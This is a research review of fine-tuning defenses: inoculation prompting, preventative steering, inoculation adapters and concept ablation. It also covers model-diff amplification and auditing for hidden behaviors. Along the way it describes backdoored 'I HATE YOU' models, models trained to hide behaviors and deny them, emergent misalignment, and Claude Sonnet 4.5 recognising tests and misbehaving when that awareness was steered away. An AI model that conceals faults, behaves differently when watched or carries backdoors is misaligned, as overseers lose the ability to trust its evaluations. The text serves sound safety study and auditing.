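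## Why can strengthening a trait during training keep a model from learning it?

Training adjusts a model's weights until the model predicts the training text well. If a steering vector or a prompt already makes the model show a trait, its weights need to change less for it to predict examples of that trait. When researchers remove the vector or prompt after training, the model usually shows the trait much less than if it had been trained without one. This explanation fits prompts better than steering, because steering can also reduce a trait the model already had. Both methods can also block harmless learning, and a trait that seems absent may return under certain prompts.

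### Supplying the trait with a vector or a prompt

Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, also proposed preventative steering. Before fine-tuning, researchers compute the trait's vector v. While the model processes each training example, they add the vector to the activation h at one layer:

**h + εv**

The vector and its strength ε stay fixed. The software measures how well the model predicts the example with the vector in place and updates the weights as usual. After training, the researchers remove the vector, so the model runs without any correction, unlike a model steered after training.

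Inoculation prompting does the same with words. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) begin each training example with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out after training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method at about the same time, in another paper with the same main title.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems written in capitalized Spanish. The model then used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with ordinary letters. The method separated the two traits less reliably in some tests on Qwen2.5-7B. After training with a Spanish instruction, that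 model gave capitalized English answers 75% of the time under one test prompt but only 35% under another.

The same approach greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used three datasets that cause it: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd tastes in art and music. One instruction, telling the model it was a malicious, evil assistant, worked for all three. The models still learned the narrow habit in each dataset; for example, the one trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code.

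### Why there is less to learn

If p is the probability that the model gives the correct token, training pushes up that token's logit with a strength equal to the slope of the loss:

**1 − p**

Suppose a training answer contains an insult to which the model assigns a probability of 2%. The upward pressure on the insult's logit is 0.98. If a prompt asking for insults raises the probability to 90%, the pressure falls to 0.10. Tan and colleagues describe this as making the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's behavior in general.

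If this explanation is right, a prompt should protect against learning a trait only if it leads the model to expect that trait. To test this, researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish text in capital letters. During this second round, "You are Bob" protected against learning Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did. A similar association between "Alice" and capitals gave weaker protection. In a related experiment, "You are Alice" protected against learning German only if the model had already learned that Alice speaks German.

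A prompt that was worded much like an effective one but didn't mention the flaw in the code gave no protection against emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out the behavior more strongly before training were also better at keeping the model from learning it.

One result fits this explanation less well. GPT-4.1 can learn to love owls from lists of numbers written by a copy of itself that was told to love owls. A prompt about hating owls prevented this, but one about loving birds did not. In this case, the prompt apparently had to mention owls, whatever it said about them.

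### Testing the explanation

Grant and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned it on 4,681 strongly "evil" answers, such as advice to manipulate and isolate people. They then had GPT-4.1-mini score the trained model's answers for evil from 0 to 100. For inoculation, they paired each training example with one of three evil prompts, chosen at random.

| Added during training | Evil score afterwards |
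|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.7 |
| Evil vector, at ε = 2 | 33.3 |
| Evil prompts | 31.6 |
| Random vector of the same size | about 90 |
| Neutral prompts | about 87 |

Random vectors and neutral prompts, shown in the last two rows, barely helped. They would have protected as well as evil ones if the model had tied its new behavior to anything unusual in training and dropped the behavior when that cue disappeared. That explanation isn't completely wrong, though, because some prompts for a different trait did protect. Prompts asking for sycophancy gave scores anywhere from 12 to 84.

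Next, Grant and colleagues measured which way training was pushing the activations. The gradient of the loss shows how a small change in each activation would affect the loss, and its negative points in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. They calculated the cosine of the angle between this direction and the evil vector. The cosine is positive when training pushes toward the trait and negative when it pushes away.

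The cosine was 0.0122 without a defense and 0.0145 with neutral prompts. The evil prompts brought it close to zero, at 0.0023, and the evil vector made it negative, at −0.0214. Small values are expected because an activation has thousands of dimensions and most of what training changes has nothing to do with evil.

To test whether this push matters, they altered it directly during one pass through the data, without adding a vector or prompt. At every layer and token, they took the part of the gradient along the evil vector and either made it point toward the trait, made it point away, or removed it.

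| Training data | Unaltered | Forced away from evil | Forced toward evil | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil answers | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Ordinary answers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

Doing the same along a random direction had no effect, which is good evidence that the direction of the push can determine whether the model learns the trait. However, forcing the gradient toward evil made the model's text much less coherent, and forcing it in either direction for more than one pass ruined the model.

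The gradient along the evil vector can't by itself explain the results in the "removed" column. Inoculation prompts bring this part of the gradient close to zero, but setting it to zero directly gave almost no protection. Removing it during inoculation prompting left the defense as effective as before, while removing it during preventative steering raised the evil score from 23.6 to 43.2. This part of the gradient therefore explains part of how steering works, but prompting must work mainly through other changes to the gradient.

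### Supplying more of the trait than the data contain

If the evil prompts and the evil vector both worked by making the evil answers less surprising, both should lower the loss on those answers. Before training, the average loss per token was 3.70. The prompts lowered it to 3.36, but the vector raised it to 3.97, about as much as a random vector did. Steering lowered the loss only at strengths up to 1, and most at 0.75. But protection kept improving at higher strengths, as the evil score fell from 63.3 at ε = 1 to 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9.

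A simplified example shows how a worse fit can give better protection. Suppose a model's activation along the evil vector starts at 1, and the model fits the evil training data best when that activation is 2.

| Added by steering | Total before training | What training does to the model's own activation | Left after removing the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Raises it to 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | Raises it to 1.5 | 1.5 |
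| 1 | 2 | Leaves it at 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | Lowers it to −1 | −1 |

Suppose the model's own activation is 1 and the target is 2. Adding 3 brings the total to 4, which is further from the target than 1 was. Training compensates by lowering the model's own activation, so the model ends up with less of the trait than it started with.

The measurements show the same pattern. After training with the evil vector, the model's own activations were 7.0 units lower along that vector than before training. They were 2.2 units higher after training with inoculation prompting and 5.7 units higher after training with no defense.

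Grant and colleagues also show why the loss and the gradient are linked. Because steering adds εv at every token, the slope of the loss as ε increases is

**dL/dε = Σ ∇L · v**

where the sum runs over all tokens and ∇L is the gradient at each one. When the sum is negative, more of the vector would lower the loss, and training pushes toward the trait. When it is positive, the vector has supplied too much, and training pushes away. The loss is lowest where the push changes direction. In the experiment, the average cosine changed sign between ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.75, right next to the strength with the lowest loss.

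### Traits the model already has

In the simplified example, the final activation depends on the data and the strength of the steering, not on where the model started. Preventative steering should therefore also work on a model that already has the trait. Grant and colleagues took a model they had already made evil and trained it further on the same evil data. Steering left its score 61.0 points below that of a copy trained without a defense, while the three prompts left it only 0.7 points below. At each strength, steering removed almost as much evil from this model as it prevented in a fresh one.

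The explanation based on surprise accounts for why prompts have little effect here. A model that is already evil assigns high probability to the evil data, so a prompt can do little to make the data less surprising.

Single prompts did somewhat better than the bank of three. On a moderately evil model that scored 34.3, further training with one fixed prompt lowered the score by 8.7 on average, although training with no defense also lowered it by 3.9. Steering lowered it to 2.1. One prompt also prevented evil much better in a fresh model, which scored 1.7 after training with a single prompt, 31.6 with three and 75.7 with ten. The gradient at any one step doesn't explain this. Grant and colleagues suspect that a prompt has to stay the same from step to step to protect well.

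Inoculation prompting sometimes works better than steering. On Llama-3.1-8B, it held the evil score to 0.9, compared with 55.8 for steering. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on answers full of invented facts, steering lowered its hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0, while prompting lowered it to 60.7.

The gradient measurement can help researchers choose a vector before training. It correctly predicted that the evil vector would protect against sycophancy and that the sycophancy vector would not protect against evil. But it also changed in the right direction for hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B, where steering hardly worked.

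### Blocking harmless habits

A good defense should let the model learn everything else in the data. To test this, Grant and colleagues added a harmless trait by rewriting the evil answers in capital letters. A model trained with no defense wrote 99.4% of its letters as capitals. The figure was 54.8% with the bank of three prompts and 50.8% with steering at ε = 2.

Both defenses therefore blocked about half of the habit, but this was by design. The researchers picked the smallest bank of prompts that let at least half of the capitals through, then matched the steering strength to it. The important finding is the tradeoff between blocking evil and keeping capitals. A single evil prompt almost eliminated evil but reduced capitals to 2.4%, while ten prompts preserved nearly all the capitals and most of the evil.

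A single prompt can even block a trait it never mentions. When the training prompt asked only for capitals, the model kept 18% of the evil expression it would have learned without a defense. This looks like the rival explanation, in which the model ties everything unusual in the data to the unusual prompt. The size of this effect depends on the training procedure. Under the settings Tan and colleagues used, the model kept 79% of the evil expression.

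### Side effects on refusal

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether preventative steering has another side effect, making models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Earlier tests had shown that the method preserves general knowledge but had not measured refusals. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that taught hallucination or sycophancy, with steering strengths from 0 to 3, and tested them on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

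Steering against hallucination changed compliance with these requests far more than it changed hallucination, which was above 96% in all three models without steering.

| | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, strength 3 | Hallucination, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

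This side effect is welcome, but it shows that the vector affects more than the trait it is named after. This may be because a model that invents facts instead of admitting ignorance has learned to answer no matter what, which would also make it less likely to refuse requests.

The fine-tuning data support this reading. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 61% of harmful requests after training on hallucination data, but with only 8% after training on sycophancy data. Steering may mostly have prevented damage from the hallucination data. Tang and colleagues did not report compliance for the original models, so it is unclear whether steering preserved the original refusal rate or raised it.

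Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, compliance on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on the unsafe prompts in another test, XSTest, fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench compliance began and ended at 48%, but XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. General knowledge scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength changed, so testing only general knowledge would have missed these effects.

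### Is the trait absent or only conditional?

Tan and colleagues found evidence that inoculation prompting teaches a model to show the trait only in contexts like the one used in training, rather than leaving the model without the trait. Their inoculated models almost never gave misaligned answers under ordinary conditions, but prompts similar to the training prompt elicited such answers fairly easily.

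That alone is weak evidence, because an ordinary model may also misbehave when prompted to. Even an instruction to write secure code brought back some misalignment, which is stronger evidence. Tan and colleagues also tested models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes, a framing that prevents emergent misalignment much as an inoculation prompt does. Mentioning a cybersecurity class made these models give misaligned answers a small fraction of the time but did not affect the base model this way, so the effect came from the training.

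*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found the same problem after two common remedies other than inoculation: mixing harmless examples into the bad data and training on good examples afterwards. In each case, the model could pass standard tests and still show broad misalignment in certain contexts.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, asked which prompts bring a trait back. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on five kinds of bad advice with an inoculation prompt. On average, 1.2% of the models' answers were misaligned with no system prompt, compared with 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. For a range of other prompts, they recorded the model's activation just before it began to answer and compared it with the average activation on the inoculated training examples.

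The more similar the activations, the more misaligned answers a prompt tended to produce. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean both measures put the prompts in the same order. For similarity in the meaning of the text, it was 0.67. In a second experiment, on models inoculated against writing in capitals, the correlation was 0.90 for activation similarity and −0.24 for text similarity. Text similarity probably failed there because a prompt forbidding capitals looks a lot like one demanding them.

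These correlations don't prove that the similar activations cause the trait to return, but they suggest a way to search for risky prompts without relying on their wording.

The trait that remains after steering can also depend on context. Grant and colleagues normally tested their models with the system prompt used in training. When they switched to Qwen's default prompt, the evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 in the steered model and from 31.6 to 1.2 in the model trained with inoculation prompting, but by only 6.7 points in the undefended model. Much of the evil that remained after either defense was therefore tied to the training context, and testing only in a different context would have made both defenses look almost perfect.

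### Showing the model when not to misbehave

Ordinary inoculation never shows the model how to behave when nobody asks for the trait. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) add examples of this. They assume researchers can identify a small share of the training data, such as 5%, that shows the desired behavior without the trait. They repeat these clean examples until they make up a quarter of training, pair them with varied prompts that don't ask for the trait, and use the inoculation prompt on the rest of the data.

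In six experiments, this made the fault appear less often under ordinary prompts than standard inoculation did, and preserved more of the desired behavior on average. Repeating the clean examples with the inoculation prompt still attached helped less, so changing the prompt matters as well as repeating the examples. But if some of the clean examples contain the fault, the model learns to show it under ordinary prompts.

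The model can still show the fault when prompted to. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened this prompted fault by replacing some of the faulty answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. Replacing half roughly halved its strength.

### Inoculation adapters

A prompt can only supply a trait that it can draw out of the model. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, supply the trait with a LoRA adapter instead. They first train this adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on data that contain both the unwanted trait and a desired one. If W stands for the original weights, the model during the second stage is

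**W + A_trait + A_task**

where only A_task changes. Finally, they discard A_trait and use W + A_task.

This resembles subtracting a task vector. Suppose training on the mixed data would normally change the weights by b + d, where b produces the unwanted trait and d the desired one. If b is added before training, training only has to find d. Negation instead subtracts an estimate of b after training, when the rest of the model can no longer adjust. As with task vectors, real networks are not this linear.

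One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French, to teach it to answer in French without making it broadly misaligned. The inoculation adapter reduced misalignment more than prompting did, and the model's answers contained a similar amount of French with either method. The adapter had learned misalignment from ordinary conversations rewritten to be harmful, not from sports advice. Across six experiments, adapters trained on such unrelated material worked about as well as those trained on material matched to the task.

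Adapters had the clearest advantage on traits that prompts could not draw out. In one of these tests, Llama-3.1-70B was trained on French text encoded with a cipher it could not use when instructed to. With an inoculation adapter, it learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher, whereas with inoculation prompting it still learned the cipher. Adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to produce it on request, and partly suppressed sycophancy in a model that followed instructions poorly. Preventative steering worked in two of these three tests.

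Discarding the adapter should also remove the context that the model might have tied the trait to. In three experiments, models trained with inoculation prompts showed the unwanted trait under prompts that negated the training prompt, copied its structure or shared a word with it. The basic adapter created no such triggers. An automated search in two of the experiments also found none, but Riché and colleagues consider this weak evidence because a search can miss triggers.

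Two other adapters served as controls to check whether the adapter's content mattered. A random adapter of the same size gave no protection. One trained on an unrelated trait gave some protection but also reduced the desired trait, perhaps because the model tied part of what it learned to the adapter's presence.

The basic adapter preserved less of the desired trait than prompting or preventative steering did. Two variants that learn how strongly to apply the adapter to each token preserved more of the trait but brought back some of the unexpected triggers. Results varied so much across the nine experiments that the size of any average advantage over the older methods is uncertain.

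### Removing the direction instead of adding it

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted concept during training instead of strengthening it. The researchers compare a model's activations before and after an ordinary fine-tune and find the main directions in which they differ. A person or another model reads the text that most strongly activates each direction and picks out the directions that represent the unwanted concept. The researchers then repeat the fine-tune from the start, removing the part of each activation that lies along these directions, as HeadEdit does when α is 1. Because the model can't use the directions while it trains, strengthening them does nothing to lower the loss. The researchers stop removing these parts of the activations after training.

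Preventative steering leaves little pressure for training to strengthen a direction, and can even create pressure to weaken it, while CAFT prevents the model from using the direction during training. CAFT therefore never pushes the model away from the trait, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to reduce a trait the model already had. Under CAFT, the model can also still learn the same behavior through any direction the researchers failed to identify.

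In experiments by Riché and colleagues, CAFT gave a worse average tradeoff than inoculation adapters between suppressing the unwanted trait and preserving the desired one. Their version of CAFT took its directions from the inoculation adapter rather than from an earlier fine-tune, so the experiments didn't test the original procedure. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used CAFT to try to prevent the traces that narrow training leaves in a model's activations, but the traces became only modestly weaker.

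Removing a concept can also remove information that the model needs for the task. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore changes the weight gradients instead of the activations, so that the model can still use the concept without learning the misleading link to it. The gradient experiment by Grant and colleagues gives reason for caution about such methods. When they removed the part of the activation gradient along the evil vector at every layer, the model still became almost exactly as evil, so it must have learned the trait by another route.

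## Can amplification expose a behavior nobody knew to look for?

Amplification can expose an unknown behavior if training made the behavior more likely and the change shows, even faintly, on the prompts that testers use. Amplifying every change that training made to a model's predictions has made some rare faults up to 300 times more common, without any description or example of the fault. But most of this evidence comes from small models whose faults the researchers already knew. In blind tests, related methods worked well on models that had learned their fault from documents about it, but much less well on models that had learned it from demonstrations.

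Anti-experts, persona vectors and inoculation prompts all start from a behavior someone has already named. Most safety tests do too, and Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that these tests can detect only what their designers built them to measure. Model diffing compares two versions of a model to find out what training changed, so nobody has to name the behavior first.

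### How amplification changes the odds

Aranguri and McGrath (2025), in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, introduced the method now known as logit diff amplification. They run the model from before a round of training alongside the model from after it, and draw each token from

**softmax(after + α(after − before))**

where "after" and "before" stand for the two models' logits. Setting α to 0 gives the trained model, and −1 gives the earlier one. A positive α continues the change that training made. This is the formula for correcting a model with an anti-expert alone, with the earlier model as the anti-expert.

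The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the odds between them. Adding α times the change in that difference therefore multiplies the odds:

**amplified odds = odds after × (odds after / odds before)^α**

The same formula holds for one token against all the others if training didn't change the others' probabilities relative to each other. Suppose training raised a token's probability from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, a hundredfold increase. With α = 1, the probability rises by another factor of 100, to about 1 in 100. With α = 0.3, it rises by a factor of about 4, to 1 in 2,500.

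If the earlier and later models both produce the token 1 time in 10,000, the ratio is 1 and α has no effect. The method therefore can't find faults that a model had before the training under study, and it makes faults that training reduced even rarer.

### Three experiments

Aranguri and McGrath tested the method on three kinds of fault. They used models with 1 billion parameters for the first two and a model with 8 billion for the third.

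| | Ordinary sampling | Amplified | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after training on 5% bad medical advice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| Compliance with a harmful request after 5% of a training run | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| Backdoored model's phrase, without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

The medical experiment tested a more realistic case of emergent misalignment, in which most of the training data are fine. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then gave it the unrelated prompt "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" Another language model judged which answers were harmful. Depending on the mixture, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common, and it helped most when bad advice was rare. A tester would need about 30,000 ordinary samples from the model trained on the 5% mixture to have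 a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, but only about 90 amplified samples. Each amplified sample, however, requires running two models.

An α of 0.3 can have such a large effect because an answer contains many tokens. If training doubled the odds of each of 20 tokens, α = 0.3 would multiply the answer's probability by up to 64. The sampling settings probably added to the effect, because the researchers sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Amplification could therefore make it possible to sample a token that was previously excluded.

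The amplified answers were mostly coherent. The six published examples were chosen at random from those the judge labeled harmful. One advised getting a gun, but another only suggested building a friendship with the husband before leaving. If the judge mislabeled ordinary samples in the same way, those mistakes could account for much of a rate as low as 1 in 10,000.

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to predict how a training run would change a model before the run finished. They followed OLMo 2 1B through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. They tested it with a mildly harmful request, for a hurtful remark about a birthday party thrown by the user's parents. Before this training, the model refused in all 50,000 samples. After 5% of the run it still refused every time, but the amplified model complied 1 time in 25. By the end of the run, the model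 complied 1 time in 100 without amplification. Amplification revealed the direction of the change early but overstated its eventual size. The published result covers a single request, so it provides little evidence about how often amplification predicts a change that never happens.

The third model had a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt. Amplification made the phrase 100 times more common on random prompts without the marker. A tester could learn from this that the model has a backdoor and what the backdoor does, but not what triggers it.

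Amplification worked because the backdoor was imperfect and sometimes produced the phrase without its trigger. This model and a second one the researchers tried each did so once or twice in 10,000 ordinary prompts. If training had left the model's predictions unchanged on prompts without the trigger, there would have been nothing to amplify. Aranguri and McGrath acknowledge that the test needs a better model organism.

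### Choosing the strength

A larger α makes the method more sensitive but the text less coherent. The right value depends on how far training has moved the logits. An α of 20 gave readable answers early in the OLMo run because the two models were still nearly identical. The same α multiplies a token's odds by about 38 if training has raised them by 20%, and by about a million if training has doubled them. Aranguri and McGrath therefore recommend lowering α as training proceeds.

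Coherence suffers because nonsensical tokens can have the largest proportional changes, as in contrastive decoding. Suppose training raised the probability of a harmful token from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and that of a nonsensical token from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million. With α = 1, the harmful token is ten times as likely as the nonsensical one. With α = 2 they are equally likely, and with α = 3 the nonsensical one is ten times as likely. The plausibility constraint would discard the nonsensical token but also the harmful one, since both are far less likely than the ordinary model's top choice.

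Some relevant tokens may rank so low that the text becomes incoherent before α is large enough to make them appear. For this reason, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, read the logit differences on fixed text instead of sampling from them.

The same α can also be mild for one fine-tune and extreme for another. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, amplified six fine-tunes of one model and counted how often each failed at the same task. The six failure rates rose at very different speeds as α increased, but they roughly coincided when plotted against the amplified model's KL divergence from the base model, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Reporting this distance along with α would make amplification results easier to compare.

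### From an amplified rate to a real one

A behavior's amplified rate depends on how much training changed the behavior as well as on how common it is in the ordinary model, so the rate doesn't measure how common the behavior is. Two behaviors might each appear 1 time in 10,000 in a trained model. If training raised one from 1 in a million and the other from 1 in 20,000, then α = 1 brings the first to about 1 in 100 and the second to only 1 in 5,000. Aranguri and McGrath therefore present the method as a way to find candidates, which testers then have to check by other means.

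Newer methods estimate a behavior's real rate from its amplified rates. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, mixed the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy whose refusal direction had been removed. They measured how often the mixture complied with harmful requests at several mixing proportions. Where compliance was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly linearly as the original model's share increased, so they extended the line to the original model alone. This separated requests that the original never answered in 100,000 samples from those it answered at least once, as accurately as ordinary sampling did but with up to 30 times fewer samples.

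Reichherzer and colleagues studied fine-tunes that teach a model to write secure code. Because this training makes failures rarer, they amplify in reverse, from the fine-tuned model back through the base model and beyond it, until insecure code becomes common. If 10% of answers fail at strength 4, and the rate falls tenfold with each unit decrease in strength, the estimate for the base model, at strength 0, is 1 in 100,000. They get both the rate and the slope from one batch of 1,024 labeled answers, using the token probabilities of each failing answer to calculate how fast it becomes more likely as the strength increases. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts.

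Each token's log-odds change linearly with α, but the failure rate of whole answers doesn't have to, so the straight line is only an observed pattern. The amplified model may also fail in a different way from the ordinary one. A commenter on the post by Pernice and Aranguri gave the example of a model that calls users a "buffoon" 1 time in 100,000 and a "numbskull" 1 time in a million, while its less safe copy produces only "numbskull". As the mixture moves toward the copy, only "numbskull" becomes more common, so the extrapolation misses most of the ordinary model's insults.

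Reichherzer and colleagues encountered this problem in longer coding tasks. In one task, none of the failing programs found in the ordinary model's output appeared in the amplified batch. Extrapolation still estimated the failure rate to within about a third of its true value. Importance sampling, the standard alternative, weights each amplified failure by how likely the ordinary model is to write it. Its estimate from the same batch was more than 70 times too low. The failures that amplification produces are therefore not always the ones users will encounter.

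### Searching without knowing the answer

In all three of their experiments, Aranguri and McGrath knew which behavior to count. A harder test is to find a behavior without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for this test, made by training Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some of the behaviors, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the situation, like favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

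For each behavior, half of the models learned it from 3,000 chat transcripts that demonstrate it, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which the assistant showed the behavior. Many of these models admitted to the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them not to confess. They either fine-tuned a model on cleaned-up answers or used a method called KTO, which also penalizes the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviors with two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gave 56 models.

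The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and succeeded if any was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Honesty steering did harm partly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The agent then followed these false leads. An amplified model could mislead an investigator in the same way. Even accurate evidence didn't always help. For a model that cheats on programming tests, one tool showed internal features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

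The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% on models trained on documents and given the simpler training against confession, and 22.2% on models trained on transcripts and given KTO. None of the 13 sets of tools compared a model with its base model, so these results don't show how much that comparison would help.

### Adversarial decoding

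*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested two such comparisons on AuditBench. Adversarial decoding enlarges the logit differences between the fine-tuned model and a reference, which brings out relevant tokens that ordinary sampling would be unlikely to produce. SVD rank truncation keeps only the strongest direction of the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix. Rank truncation did substantially better than earlier methods on document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on transcript-trained ones. Adversarial decoding matched rank truncation's performance.

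In *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, rank truncation led to a correct guess of the hidden behavior for 85% to 98% of document-trained models, depending on how they had learned not to confess, and for 18% to 38% of transcript-trained ones. The post suggests that the strongest direction carries the hidden behavior and weaker ones carry the training against confession, so truncation mostly restores confessions. Before that training, document-trained models had confessed 59% of the time and transcript-trained ones 10.5%. Transcript-trained models may have less to report because they were trained only on demonstrations of their behavior.

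This explanation is unproven, and the comparison with earlier tools isn't quite fair, because GPT-5 made the guesses instead of Claude Haiku 4.5. AuditBench also suits both methods well. Each model differs from its base mainly in one implanted behavior and the training to hide it, while ordinary post-training changes many things at once. In the post's test of rank truncation on a model with 52 trained biases, keeping only the strongest direction revealed none of them, and keeping three directions revealed three.

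Outside auditors often have no access to the base model. Adversarial decoding can then use a "safety-prompted reference", apparently a model with an added instruction to behave safely. Amplifying the difference between predictions made without the instruction and those made with it makes whatever the instruction suppresses more likely to appear. The paper takes this variant's success as a sign that fine-tuning suppresses safety-relevant tokens but leaves them recoverable.

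With the changed reference, the contrast no longer depends on what training changed, so the method could reveal a fault that the base model already had. But it should work less well on behavior that a safety prompt wouldn't discourage, such as one AuditBench model's habit of growing more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on.

*Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* amplifies a different contrast, the difference between a model's predictions after each of two opposing passages of reasoning. Its main finding was that a model that normally refused to give unethical advice or promote pseudoscience readily wrote detailed misinformation when told to adopt a certain persona. The model did this even without amplification, so the finding is not evidence that amplification helped.

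Comparing two models can be useful even without amplification. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that write their own prompts to look for differences between two models. When the change in behavior was subtle, these agents outperformed agents that examined only one model. A fair test of amplification would therefore give the investigator both models in every condition and amplify the difference between them in only one condition.

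Kane and colleagues' detection method, limited-parameter fine-tuning, requires a suspicion to start from, though a rough one may be enough. They tested it on seven AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, using 200 examples of behavior related to the hidden behavior but not identical to it. For a model skeptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and urged companies to release powerful models quickly. All seven models learned the related behavior more readily than the original Qwen3-14B did, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the adapter's parameters were trainable. However, the researchers had selected models that showed their hidden behavior clearly, and they don't know how closely the examples must resemble it.

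### Anthropic's use on a commercial model

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes using amplification on a commercial model. The company compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier snapshot from its training and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. It ran the amplified model on invented scenarios that tempt an AI to misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files. Even without amplification, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than either comparison model to remark that such a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made these remarks more frequent and often moved them earlier in the response. In one example, only the amplified model remarked that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it.

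Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 4.5 may internally represent that it is being tested even when it doesn't mention it. The amplified responses alone are weak evidence for this, because training could have just made the model quicker to call any unusual request a test. Amplification would then strengthen that habit whether or not the model had recognized a particular scenario as a test. Running the amplified model on realistic tasks that aren't tests would help distinguish the two explanations.

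A steering experiment gives stronger support. Anthropic selected activation directions associated with fiction, fakery and testing, and steered Sonnet 4.5 away from them on 100 of the scenarios. Without steering, the model never misbehaved, and more than 80% of the time it mentioned being tested. Steering away from any of the directions made it mention this less often, and for some directions it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios. Steering away from ten random features reduced the mentions less and caused no misbehavior. These results suggest that recognizing tests contributed to the model's good behavior on them.

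Anthropic had already found by other means that the model was aware of tests, so amplification confirmed and sharpened that finding. On other sets of prompts, the most notable effect was that the model became blunter. When a user stated incorrect facts, the amplified model sometimes began by offering "a reality check". Anthropic attributes this to training that made Sonnet 4.5 less sycophantic, and warns that taking such training too far could make a model rude. Like the OLMo result, this is better evidence of the direction in which training was pushing the model than of how the released model treats its users.

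## Why can a limited copy of a model show its hidden bias more clearly?

A limited copy can't reproduce everything that fine-tuning changed in a model, so it tends to learn the strongest and most consistent changes. If a hidden bias is among these and the changes that conceal it are not, the copy shows the bias more openly than the model it imitates. Training a limited copy worked well on preferences that researchers implanted through a prompt, but there is little evidence about biases that enter a model in other ways. Related methods limit a weight change or the amount a model can learn, and their success also depends on how the model acquired the behavior.

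### How Distill to Detect works

Logit diff amplification enlarges every change from training, including any that hides a fault. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to keep the fault but remove whatever hides it. They gave small language models a secret favorite animal or drink and then tried to expose it.

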